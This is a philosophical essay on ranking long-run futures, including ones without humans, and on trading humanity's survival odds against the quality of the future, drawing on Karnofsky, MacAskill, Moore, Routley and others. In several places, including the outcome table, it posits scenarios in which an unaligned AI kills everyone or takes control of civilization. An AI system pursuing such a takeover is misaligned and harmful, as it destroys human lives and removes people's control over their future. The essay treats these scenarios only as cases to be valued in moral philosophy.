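# Ranking Futures Without Humans, and Trading Survival Against the Quality of the Future

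## The question and the terms it needs

Ranking long-run futures is a problem in moral philosophy. The task is to say which of the ways the universe might go over the next millions or billions of years would be better, and by how much. Some possible futures contain no humans. Artificial intelligence, aliens, or a species that evolves on Earth after humans have gone might run them, and some contain no minds at all. Philosophers call a theory that ranks outcomes by how good they are an axiology, and distinguish it from a theory of what anyone ought to do. A second problem, which depends on the first, is how much of humanity's chance of surviving would be worth giving up for a better future if it does survive.

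Suppose the world's governments must choose between two policies. Under the first, they give a permanent world authority the power to inspect every laboratory and stop every war. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving, but the authority also keeps law and custom roughly as they are, and the resulting civilization, though comfortable, is a bit less than half as good as the best one within reach. Under the second, governments rely on looser treaties, and the chance of survival falls to 60%. The civilization that the survivors build is somewhat more than half as good as the best, because people stay free to notice and correct their mistakes.

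That description alone isn't enough to choose between these policies. The second policy adds thirty percentage points to the chance that humanity does not survive, and how bad that is depends on what happens afterwards. If the universe then stays empty of minds forever, humanity loses everything it might have built. If a machine civilization full of contented beings takes over, or aliens settle the same stars, the loss is smaller. If the successor civilization torments its members, the outcome is much worse than an empty universe, and the case for the safer policy is stronger.

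### Karnofsky's question

Questions this large belong to macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect the very long-run future and which large-scale aims should therefore come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field. The *Macrostrategy Research Group* at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute worked largely on existential risks, which it defined as events that endanger the survival of intelligent life from Earth or threaten to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for a valuable future. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, the field still has no agreed name, and probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on the parts of it that concern AI.

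Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published a list of problems he wanted somebody to solve, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). One question was how we should value various possible long-run outcomes relative to each other if very powerful AI leads to lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can later undo. His appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, describes four kinds of outcome. "Utopia" is approximately as good as possible, and "dystopia" is approximately as bad as possible. "Paperclipping" is a world run by misaligned AI, named after a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. "Middling" worlds include a vast civilization under a world government whose leaders reflect little or don't much care whether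 others flourish, a very good but tiny human world that a misaligned AI leaves alone, and a world where many powers coexist and compete without any ever gaining dominance.

Karnofsky thought the answer mattered for AI strategy because of a trade-off between getting powerful AI into the right hands and promoting caution. Most actions that help the right people get it first also risk speeding up its development and feeding a race, which leaves less room for safety work. Most actions that promote caution make the right people less likely to get it first, because trustworthy people are the most likely to slow down when asked. For example, a campaign for caution might make paperclipping slightly less likely but make it much more likely that a callous government gets the technology first. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally bad will oppose the campaign, while someone who thinks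 paperclipping is far worse may support it, even if they agree on every probability. Karnofsky therefore suggested that insight into how to value paperclipping could be as useful as insight into how likely it is.

He was dissatisfied with the answers he had found. Most came from people who were "all-in" on an ethical system in which nearly all that matters is the odds of utopia (or, for some, of dystopia), and who treated disagreement as a mere difference of goals. He doubted that many people would endorse this on reflection, including those who insist that they would. He also hoped for compromise valuations that people with different values could all gain by acting on, and he expected moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is right) to be crucial. He knew of nobody who was trying to make a direct best guess.

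Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open problems for people who give great weight to the far future, divides part of the same question into smaller ones. How bad would the future be after an existential catastrophe, and does that depend on the kind of catastrophe? How likely are beings that can act morally, or whose interests count morally, to evolve on Earth afterwards? How valuable would the future be if aliens influenced it and we did not?

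### What "extinction" and "survival" can mean

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Participants debated whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by raising the value of the futures in which we survive. The philosopher William MacAskill expected the word "extinction" to confuse people, so he distinguished two senses of it.

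Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, which includes descendant species, post-humans and uploads (human minds running on computers). Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. Human extinction can happen without total extinction. An AI might kill every human and keep a civilization going for as long as it can, or another animal might evolve higher intelligence and build a civilization. MacAskill's example is a civilization of *Gorilla sapiens*.

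If "extinction" means total extinction, most work on AI safety does not reduce its probability, because the feared AI would be intelligent life from Earth. Such work instead improves the futures in which "we" survive, where "we" includes that AI. A person could think that stopping a superintelligence from killing humanity is the most important task in the world and still correctly vote for better futures over less extinction. MacAskill therefore suggested replacing the two aims with four: securing any future at all for intelligent life from Earth, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely.

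"Survival" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that the human lineage continues, or that intelligence originating on Earth continues. It can also mean avoiding an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys nearly all the value the long-run future could have had, with or without human extinction. *Against Maxipok*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, describes such a catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction would. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets the value of the best feasible future at 100% and calls a future "near zero" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By its definition, we survive this century if nothing has happened by 2100 that all but guarantees a near-zero future.

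In a fourth sense, survival means that humans, or successors they have chosen, keep control of the civilization that began on Earth. This sense is the most useful for comparing human with non-human futures, so "survival" has this meaning from here on, except where a source uses it differently. Quite ordinary scenarios can count as survival in some of the four senses but not in others.

| What happens | Human lineage continues | Intelligence from Earth continues | Near-total loss avoided | Humans or chosen successors in control |
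|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no other minds ever arise | No | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills everyone and another species later builds a civilization | No | Yes, after a gap | Depends on that civilization | No |
| An unaligned AI kills everyone and spreads machines that feel nothing | No | Yes | No, if only experience matters | No |
| An unaligned AI takes control and leaves some humans a comfortable reserve | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the AI does elsewhere | No |
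| Humans stay in charge of a vast and miserable civilization | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An unaligned AI is one whose goals are not those its makers intended. This definition leaves open whether its goals are worthless and whether it has experiences. The last row of the table shows that survival in the sense of control does not guarantee anything good.

### The futures to compare

Eight kinds of outcome come up again and again:

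- a good human future, at or near the best that humans could feasibly reach;
- a mediocre human future, pleasant perhaps, but far short of that;
- a universe run by unaligned AI that has experiences, so that things can go well or badly for it;
- a universe run by unaligned AI that has none;
- an alien civilization that settles the space humans would have used;
- a later species on Earth that builds its own civilization;
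- a lifeless universe;
- a universe in which suffering predominates, whoever is in charge of it.

The line between the first two needs care because "mediocre" can cover worlds that most people would be delighted to live in. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future at least half. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this world could fall far short of the best, because it might achieve very little compared with a civilization spread across a galaxy, or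 contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants don't see. Their view is open to dispute, but the example shows how high the top of the scale may be.

### Putting numbers on futures

To compare gambles between such outcomes, we need a number for the value of each outcome. Let 0 be the value of a universe with no minds and 1 the value of the best feasible future. Futures worse than a universe with no minds have negative values.

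Gambles define the numbers in between. Moorhouse and MacAskill count eutopia as more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than that other future for certain. Similarly, a future has value 0.4 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of an empty universe. A future has value −1 if an even gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that not every reasonable moral view allows comparisons this precise, but they think a wide variety do.

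This way of assigning numbers has uncomfortable results. If common-sense utopia, a world of happy, free people, scores below 0.6, then one should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of that utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view implies such choices, and say that it does not seem intuitively obvious to them. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warned against picturing a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best as barren or neutral. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher.

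The expected value of a policy is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Three symbols are enough for most of what follows. Let p be the probability of survival, v the expected value of the future given survival, and r the expected value of the future without it. Then

expected value = p × v + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose the comfortable, frozen civilization of the opening example has a v of 0.40 and the freer one a v of 0.55. If nothing of value follows when humanity fails, r is 0, and the safer policy scores 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 while the riskier one scores 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. If r is instead 0.2, because a fairly good non-human civilization would probably take humanity's place, the safer policy rises to 0.38 and the riskier one to 0.41, so the order reverses. If r is −0.2, the safer policy is well ahead, at 0.34 to 0.25. The two policies tie when r is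 0.1. The exchange rate between p and v, meaning how much p one should give up for a given gain in v, therefore depends on r.

Both v and r are averages over very different outcomes. If failure leads half the time to an empty universe and half the time to an AI civilization worth 0.2, r is 0.1. The outcomes averaged in v may include some terrible worlds. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that an effort to secure a long happy future for humanity also raises the chance of a long miserable one. We therefore need an argument that v is positive and a further argument that v is greater than r.

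Some authors use only two numbers. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of the future if we survive; with his illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, the product is 0.08. He can leave out r because he defines failing to survive as ending up with a future of roughly zero value. An AI civilization worth 0.2 then counts as survival, and its value goes into v. Moving the boundary between survival and non-survival changes p, v and r, but not the overall expected value.

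### Where the zero sits

Placing the zero at the empty universe is a convention, because adding the same amount to every outcome would raise the expected value of every policy equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Forethought places the zero differently, defining value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Total extinction then scores 0 whatever else the universe contains.

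The two conventions give different numbers when aliens are taken into account. Suppose that, if life from Earth disappeared, aliens would fill our region of space with a civilization worth 0.3. On the scale with an empty universe at zero, total extinction scores 0.3, and a takeover by unfeeling machines that spread and keep the aliens out scores 0. On Forethought's measure, the same outcomes score 0 and −0.3. The difference between them is still 0.3, but the takeover is no longer "near zero", so the definition given earlier would absurdly count it as survival. Forethought notices this problem and proposes using a takeover by non-sentient AI that spreads and pursues some valueless goal as the baseline in such cases.

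The empty universe is a convenient zero only if all empty universes are equally good. Some philosophers have denied this because a beautiful world might be better than an ugly one even if nobody sees either. The sign of a future is also contested. On a suffering-focused view, an axiology that gives suffering more weight than happiness of the same size, many inhabited futures that others would place above zero fall below it.

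## Whether one universe without minds can be better than another

A pandemic that killed every intelligent creature from Earth would leave the stars and planets as they were. An AI that felt nothing might spread across the galaxy and turn those stars and planets into paperclips. Neither outcome contains any experience, so if only experience has value, they are equally good. Someone may still feel that the galaxy of paperclips is worse. If that feeling is right, some ways of losing the future are worse than others even when no mind survives, and we would have to specify which kind of empty universe counts as zero on the value scale.

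### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, examined the things people commonly call good and found none that seemed good apart from human life, or at least from some consciousness or feeling. His main example was beauty. People call scenery good, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. In his view, people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. Later in the book, he treated the ultimate good as "Desirable Consciousness".

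G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he for one did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth with no redeeming feature. Nobody has ever seen either world and nobody ever can. Moore thought that the beautiful world was still better. His argument has three premises:

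1. If nothing is good or bad apart from consciousness, two worlds that never contain any consciousness cannot differ in value.
2. Neither the beautiful world nor the filthy one ever contains any consciousness.
3. The beautiful world is better than the filthy one.

It follows that something is good or bad apart from consciousness. The first premise only restates Sidgwick's claim in more detail. The second is true by stipulation, although Moore's wording excludes only human observers and the argument must also exclude animals such as gulls and flies. The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Moore supported it by asking what we should do if we could create one of the two worlds and could achieve nothing better. He thought we would have a positive duty to choose the beautiful one. He granted that such a choice will almost certainly never come up, and that in real choices some effect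 on conscious beings always matters more than mere beauty.

Moore's thought experiment applies his method of isolation. To find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, meaning value as an end rather than as a means, we ask whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. Isolation removes any usefulness the thing might have. But when we compare two isolated worlds, we learn only how they rank. The beautiful world could have positive value and the filthy one none, or the beautiful world could have no value and the filthy one negative value.

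Sidgwick died in 1900 and never saw the argument, but he had already given reasons to reject the third premise in a passage that Moore quotes and disputes in *Hedonism*. Sidgwick asked readers to reflect calmly on whether material objects are desirable apart from any relation to conscious existence, and it seemed clear to him that they are not. He also observed that common sense praises beauty, knowledge and similar ideals roughly in proportion to the pleasure they bring. He admitted that this could not settle the matter, because some cultivated people value art and knowledge as ends. Sidgwick and Moore thus mostly had opposite intuitions about the third premise.

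Moore did not hold his view of the two worlds for long. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) lists his verdict on the two worlds among the book's most contested claims in the years after it appeared. By 1912, in *Ethics*, Moore thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness. He thought that badness required feeling too, so on this view neither world is intrinsically good or bad. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless its existence entails that somebody is having an experience.

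Moore's change of mind is some evidence that the intuition behind his thought experiment is unstable, though it doesn't refute the experiment. He gave up the intuition without ever becoming a hedonist, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good, because he believed that a whole can be worth more than its parts added together. Suppose that admiring a waterfall is worth *a* in itself, the waterfall's existence is worth *b*, and admiring a waterfall that really exists is worth an extra *c*. The total is *a* + *b* + *c*. If *b* is zero, admiring a real waterfall is still worth more than admiring an imaginary one, but the waterfall's reality matters only when somebody is looking. A defender of Sidgwick can use this to explain why the beautiful world seems better, since in every case we have ever met, someone was there to look and real beauty did make a difference.

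### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, described the last human survivor of a worldwide collapse, who kills every animal and plant he can reach. Routley thought this would be wrong even if the killing were painless. The example has since become a standard argument that nature has intrinsic value, but Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, shows that Routley first used the example against a rule he took to be central to Western ethics, that people may do what they wish so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Routley argued that the rule is false because the last man follows it and still acts wrongly.

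We can agree with Routley about the man without taking a view about the world he leaves behind. Someone who spends his last days killing for fun shows contempt for everything around him. We can condemn him for that contempt, just as we condemn a person who spits on a stranger's grave without supposing that the corpse is worse off.

In Routley's second case, the last people have no bad motive. Radiation has made them sterile, and they know it. They humanely kill the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep people employed so that they worry less about the end. Routley thought they also behave badly. Lamb points out that this version lets us weigh real benefits to people against the value of what they destroy. When the philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold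 the story in 1979, he spoiled this comparison by making the last people act out of bitterness, which brings back a bad motive.

Even so, when we judge the last people, we are still judging what somebody did. To judge outcomes alone, we can remove the agent. Suppose the last human has died peacefully of old age, and an asteroid heading for the Earth will either sterilise the planet or pass by. If it would be better for the asteroid to miss, that is a fact about the outcomes, because nobody's motives, duties or character are involved.

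Most people would probably hope that it misses, but the Earth still has elephants and otters on it, and a painless death would deprive them of any pleasures they had ahead of them. So someone who thinks that only experience matters can share the hope. Richard and Val Routley saw the same difficulty in a related example about wilderness, and said it needed a version without sentient creatures to work against people who already give weight to animals. A case that bears on universes without minds can therefore include no life beyond moss and bacteria, and the intuition is likely to be weaker in such a case.

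### Four mindless universes

Imagine four universes with equal amounts of matter. The first is bare rock. The second has planets covered in plants and microbes. The third is full of paintings, sculptures and buildings as fine as any on Earth, left by makers who have all died. In the fourth, machines have turned everything into paperclips and then shut down. Nothing in any of them feels anything, nothing that feels will ever evolve, and no visitor will ever come. Without these conditions, we might prefer the second universe only because it could one day produce minds.

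If only experience has value, all four universes have the same value. Views on which other things also have value lead to different rankings.

| What has value, apart from experience | Ranking of the four universes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All four tie |
| Life | Plants and microbes first; rock, art and paperclips tie |
| Whatever is natural | Plants and rock tie; art and paperclips tie below them |
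| Beauty | Art, then plants, then rock, then paperclips |
| Organised complexity | Plants, then art, then rock, then paperclips |

Valuing life and valuing nature give different rankings, as the table shows, though people often speak of the two together. A person who values whatever is natural must count carving barren rock into statues as a loss, and must value the rock's dull interior as much as its surface. Lamb suspects that even the most ardent environmentalists would find it peculiar to say that the molten rock deep inside the Earth has intrinsic value. Valuing life avoids that result, but it gives no reason to prefer bare rock to the paperclips unless the machines destroyed living planets to make them.

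The ranking for beauty is the easiest to dispute. Moore's beautiful world contained no works of art, and its mountains, stars and sunsets could mostly exist on a lifeless planet. The philosopher Stanley Benn, however, applied Routley's idea to art. He argued that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction.

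The complexity that people admire in a cell or a cathedral is organised, meaning that many different parts fit together. The simplest measure of complexity, the length of a thing's shortest exact description, does not capture this. By that measure a random heap of rubble is more complex than a cathedral, because the rubble has no pattern that would shorten its description. Paperclips do badly by either standard, since one description covers them all. The factories and spacecraft that made them would do much better, so someone who values organised complexity might rank a universe still full of working machinery well above bare rock, even if the AI in charge has no conscious experience.

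The paperclip universe comes last or ties for last in every row. So on all of these views, turning an empty galaxy into finished paperclips makes it no better, and on some it makes it worse.

### Wanting art and thinking it better

In an online discussion of futures full of suffering, one commenter asked whether readers would rather have a lifeless universe full of excrement or one full of brilliant art. The commenter chose the art and thought the choice needed no deeper principle to justify it. A person can simply want the atoms of the universe arranged a certain way and act on that wish, even though nobody will be around to care.

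This claim is weaker than Moore's. If the beautiful world is better, a person who prefers the filthy one is making a mistake, whereas if the choice is a bare preference, people who choose differently merely want different things. One way to tell which view you hold is to imagine a pill that would make you prefer the excrement to the art. If you only prefer the art, you would have no reason to choose it after taking the pill, but if the art is better, choosing the excrement would still be a mistake.

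The distinction weakens Moore's argument. Sidgwick had said that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty that no one would see, and even one person with the commenter's preference casts doubt on that. But Sidgwick's main claim was that nothing is good apart from consciousness, and a preference for art doesn't count against that claim. Moore inferred what is better from what we would choose to create, and people who would make the same choice can reject that inference.

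On some theories, preferences do give things value. The philosopher Robert Elliot considered preference utilitarianism, on which an outcome is good if it gives people what they want, whether or not they ever feel satisfied. If Routley wants forests of mountain ash to be standing in 2078, that is a reason to assign value to those forests then, even if he is dead. As Elliot saw it, somebody has to value a thing at some time, but not necessarily while it exists. An unseen universe of art could then be better than one of paperclips because people who died long ago wanted the art.

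On such a theory, though, the ranking depends on what those people happened to want, and would reverse if they had cared most about paperclips. Routley objected to this kind of dependence, arguing that the survival of the blue whale shouldn't depend on what humans know about or see on television. People also want incompatible things. Lamb notes that someone who traces all value to valuers must then either call the same thing both valuable and vile, or say that it is valuable for one person and vile for another. Neither answer gives the single ranking of futures we need to choose between policies.

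### The observer we bring with us

One simple explanation of Moore's intuition is that we mistake our reactions to imagined scenes for a judgement about worlds that nobody sees. We compare the two worlds by imagining that we are looking at them, and we feel pleasure at the beautiful one and disgust at the filthy one. If this explanation is right, the intuition is not evidence about unseen worlds. Disgust is an especially poor guide here, because it plausibly evolved to keep us away from disease, and Moore's filthy world contains nobody who could fall ill.

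Moore's definition of beauty makes this explanation more persuasive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Principia Ethica* defines the beautiful as something it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. On that definition, calling the first world beautiful means that admiring it would be good. It is unclear why that would make the world better if nobody ever admires it.

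One answer is that an imagined scene needs no imagined spectator. We can imagine an avalanche on an empty mountain without imagining anyone there to see it, even though we are the ones imagining it. Our feelings also guide our judgements about other people. We may think it bad that a stranger is in pain on a remote island partly because the thought distresses us, but it would be absurd to conclude that only our own distress is bad. If relying on feeling discredits Moore's judgement, it seems to discredit ordinary compassion too.

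I think of a difference that this answer overlooks.

The stranger's pain still hurts the stranger when we stop thinking about it, but nobody is left in the filthy world to be bothered by the filth. The philosopher Don Mannison stated the general principle that a world without valuers is a world without values. A defender of Moore denies this principle, so it can't be used as a premise against him. Defining "value" so that it requires valuers doesn't settle the matter either. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, argued that the ordinary use of words like "value" doesn't include this requirement, and that a definition which adds it is a substantive claim that we may reject.

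According to *The Modal Last Man* (2011), a blog post about a talk by Lamb, Routley's answer was that a thing can have value without any actual valuer. Nicholas Rescher similarly held that an unseen sunset has value because a person placed in front of it would enjoy it. This view makes value depend on a possible observer, so we have to decide which possible observers count, since a fly would enjoy Moore's filthy world. Lamb objects that Rescher's proposal merely extends the privileged position of humans to possible worlds.

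The debunking explanation weakens the case for beauty more than the case for life, because what counts as filth depends on the creature that smells it, whereas a plant can flourish or wither with no one watching. Defenders of life therefore have a standard that needs no observer, though it doesn't show that flourishing is good when nothing feels it. Value without minds seems possible but poorly supported, so belief in it warrants only modest confidence.

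### If the value is real but small

Moore held in 1903 that unseen beauty has some value, but very little compared with the enjoyment of it. The universe contains an enormous amount of matter, so a tiny value per star might add up to a great deal. Suppose that a galaxy has a hundred billion star systems, and that a beautiful system without minds is worth a billionth as much as a system full of flourishing minds. If every system in the galaxy is beautiful and none has minds, the whole galaxy is worth as much as 100 systems full of flourishing minds.

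An inhabited galaxy can still be better than the empty one. If a civilization settles a single system and leaves the rest alone, the galaxy keeps almost all of its beauty and gains the value of the civilization, for a total of about 101. Minds make the galaxy worse only if they destroy more mindless value than their experiences add. In this example, a civilization would have to spoil more than a billion systems for every one that it filled with flourishing minds. If it lived in one system and ground the rest of the galaxy to grey dust, the galaxy would be worth 1 instead of 100.

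These sums hold only if mindless value grows in proportion to the amount of matter, and it may not. A second copy of a beautiful planet might add less value than the first, and a billionth copy might add none, so the total value would have a limit, however much matter there was. Moore's principle that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts allows this. Someone could also hold that no amount of unseen beauty outweighs even one good experience. Mindless value would then matter only in comparing futures that were equal in experience, such as the pandemic and the paperclips.

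Even with simple addition, the effect on most choices is slight. Suppose the best feasible future, with flourishing minds in all hundred billion systems, is worth 1 and bare rock is worth 0. The beautiful empty galaxy is then worth one billionth. If failure to survive leaves a beautiful galaxy instead of a ruined one, *r*, the expected value of the future without survival, rises by a billionth, which is far less than the error in any estimate of the probability of survival. The difference could decide a choice only if the inhabited future is itself worth almost exactly nothing, or if every available outcome is empty of minds. It would matter in many more cases to someone who thinks a living but mindless galaxy is worth a tenth of the best future, but that person would need a much stronger argument than Moore's two worlds.

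## What could make a universe of non-human minds good

A galaxy run by machines or aliens could be as good as one run by humans, as worthless as bare rock, or worse than either. The answer depends on what the minds in it are like, and philosophers disagree about which features of a mind matter. There are five main candidates:

- consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, which people have while awake or dreaming and lack under general anaesthesia;
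- pleasure and pain, meaning experiences that feel good or bad to whoever has them;
- satisfied desires, whether or not the one who had them ever finds out;
- agency and reflection, the ability to pursue goals and to ask whether they are worth pursuing;
- goods such as friendship, art and knowledge, which some philosophers think improve a life over and above any pleasure they bring.

In humans these five features usually occur together. A woman who spends an evening playing string quartets with friends has all of them, and we rarely need to say which made the evening good. Artificial or alien minds might have some of the features without the others, so we need to consider cases where only some are present.

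Moral status also differs from welfare. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that we could wrong it. Its welfare is how well or badly its life goes for it. We might have a duty not to kill a being whose life is going neither well nor badly, but a universe full of such beings might be no better than an empty one.

### A society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society far richer and more technologically advanced than any on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Its machines could design spacecraft and trade with one another without experiencing anything.

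The best argument that consciousness is necessary for value starts from the idea that a benefit must benefit somebody. A power station is good because it lights homes, and a lit home is good because the people inside like to see what they are doing. If we follow such a chain through Bostrom's society, we never reach anyone who experiences a benefit. If a fault stopped every machine there at once, production and research would end, but it is hard to identify anyone who would be harmed.

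Some philosophers think the fault harms the machines themselves. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) lists several ways in which a system without experience might still be benefited or harmed. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, for example, defend the view that desires and knowledge could contribute to welfare without experience. On that view, the fault harms the machines because it frustrates their plans. Another argument is that if pain is fundamentally a physical process, a machine might contain a process that closely resembles pain and only just fails to count as an experience. It would be surprising if so small a difference removed all moral importance.

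What we count as a desire matters here. A thermostat acts to keep a room at twenty degrees, yet nobody thinks we harm it by opening a window. A machine that plans for decades and revises its plans has something much closer to a desire. But if it differs from the thermostat only in complexity, someone who thinks we don't harm the thermostat may reasonably think we don't harm the machine by frustrating its plans.

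Even if consciousness is necessary for value, it may not be good in itself. A mind that saw only a uniform grey field for a thousand years, and had no thoughts, feelings or wishes, would be conscious throughout, but it's difficult to say what its existence would add to the universe.

### Vulcans and uniform bliss

Pleasure and pain are the easiest things to defend as good or bad for non-human minds. Someone in agony can know that it is bad without a theory or even a concept of herself, and it seems that the same agony would be just as bad in a machine or an alien. This is a good reason to think that pleasure and pain are enough to make a life go well or badly. Hedonists also think that nothing else can make a life go well or badly.

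David Chalmers offers a case against hedonism in his book *Reality+* (2022). He imagines extreme versions of the Vulcans from *Star Trek*, who see, hear and think consciously but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He thinks they would still matter morally. If he is right, a being can have moral status without any capacity to feel good or bad.

A hedonist can answer that a Vulcan loses nothing by dying, because it had no pleasures ahead of it. Most of us find that hard to accept about a Vulcan astronomer halfway through a life's work. It is easier to accept about a Vulcan who wants nothing, plans nothing and stares at a wall, but that Vulcan is very like the mind in the grey field. So the case seems persuasive in large part because the Vulcans have projects, and it supports conscious desire or conscious thought better than it supports bare awareness.

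The thought experiment of uniform bliss tests whether pleasure is the only thing that improves a future. Suppose a civilization converts a galaxy into hedonium, a hypothetical substance that yields the most pleasure possible per kilogram. Each piece feels the same intense delight from moment to moment, but has no memories, friends, plans or knowledge. If pleasure is all that counts, and a kilogram of hedonium produces a thousand times as much of it as a kilogram of happy human, the converted galaxy is a thousand times better than one with the same mass of happy people.

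Many people recoil from this. They may be reacting partly to their own boredom when they picture the galaxy from outside, though nothing inside it is bored. Moore's judgement about his two worlds may rest on the opposite mistake, of counting our own enjoyment of a beautiful scene that nobody is there to see. Someone who accepts this could still think the galaxy poor, because it contains no understanding and nobody who cares about anybody else.

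Another objection to hedonium is that a second copy of an experience adds little or no value. On the most extreme version, a whole galaxy of hedonium is worth no more than a single piece. But the same ought to hold for torment, and then torturing a million identical minds would be no worse than torturing one. Few people will accept that. Someone who makes the objection could reply that only copies of pain add up, but they would then need to explain why.

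### A paperclip maker that gets its way

The desire view is appealing because it measures each being's welfare by that being's own desires. We can ask whether an alien gets what it wants without having to decide what it ought to enjoy. The view also explains why a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him is worse off than he feels, since he wanted them to love him and they don't.

A civilization of conscious machines might want only to make paperclips, and succeed completely. If satisfied desires were all that mattered, this would be one of the best possible futures, better than any human one in which people sometimes fail to get what they want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that pure preference utilitarianism fails in cases involving such beings, and also in cases involving possible people and sadists. The view makes the pain of sadists' victims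 partly good because the sadists want it. The problem with possible people is that if every satisfied desire makes the universe better, we could improve it by mass-producing minds that want only for seven to be a prime number.

Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI safety sometimes go too far in dismissing the wishes of strange minds, after learning from the paperclip example how unappealing an arbitrary being's goals can be. If a conscious machine asked for one paperclip and we would lose nothing by handing it over, it would be decent to do so. We can do that for the machine's sake without believing that paperclips are worth having, and without wanting a galaxy of such machines.

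The machines might be better if they were more reflective. Caviola and Saad describe robust agency as the pursuit of goals through capacities such as reflection, rational self-assessment and the ability to represent reasons. Robust agency is a plausible ground for moral status, because a being that can ask what it should do has a point of view that we override when we force it to do something else. Reflection is also how a civilization notices its mistakes, so it has great practical value even if it doesn't ground moral status.

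Reflecting on one's aims doesn't necessarily lead to good ones. A paperclip maker that reviews its aims will judge them by how many paperclips they would produce, and so will approve of the ones it already has. Agency isn't necessary for value either, because an animal or a newborn baby in pain is badly off even if it doesn't reflect on anything.

### Goods we might not recognise

Imagine two people who feel equal pleasure and believe that all their desires for friendship are satisfied. One has real friends, while the other's friends are actors. Most people think the first person's life is better. A desire theorist can explain this by pointing out that the second person wanted real friends. But if she never cared whether her friends were real, and her life still seems to lack something, then friendship looks like a good in its own right.

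It is hard to list such goods in a way that would apply to an alien culture. Beings that live in tidal pools, for example, might have no fixed boundaries between individuals. They might spend centuries arranging salts into patterns that they sense chemically and that give them a feeling no human has had. They might have nothing we would call a friend, a painting or a scientific theory. These beings would score close to zero on a list of human goods, but they may do very well on a more abstract list that includes caring about another mind, making something difficult and understanding how things work.

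Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value*, an encyclopaedia article last edited in 2017, allows for this kind of civilization, even though it might look completely bizarre at first and seem to lack anything we know how to value. Its standard is what we would come to care about if we knew more, thought for longer and changed ourselves in directions we thought right, rather than what we care about now. A human who spent a thousand years learning the chemistry might find the salt patterns magnificent. The test is hard to apply because nobody can study for a thousand years, and different people might come to value different things.

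### How the five cases rank

The table gives each case a stipulated score between 0 and 1 on each feature. Each future has the same number of beings. Bostrom's machines are assumed to have desires, agency and knowledge in the unfelt sense, and to match Chalmers's Vulcans in everything except consciousness. The paperclip makers feel a mild glow when they finish a clip, plan well and rarely question their aims.

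| Future | Conscious-ness | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Agency and reflection | Friendship, art, knowledge | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's unconscious society | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chalmers's Vulcans | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Uniform bliss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conscious paperclip makers | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.008 |
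| Alien tidal-pool culture | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.245 |

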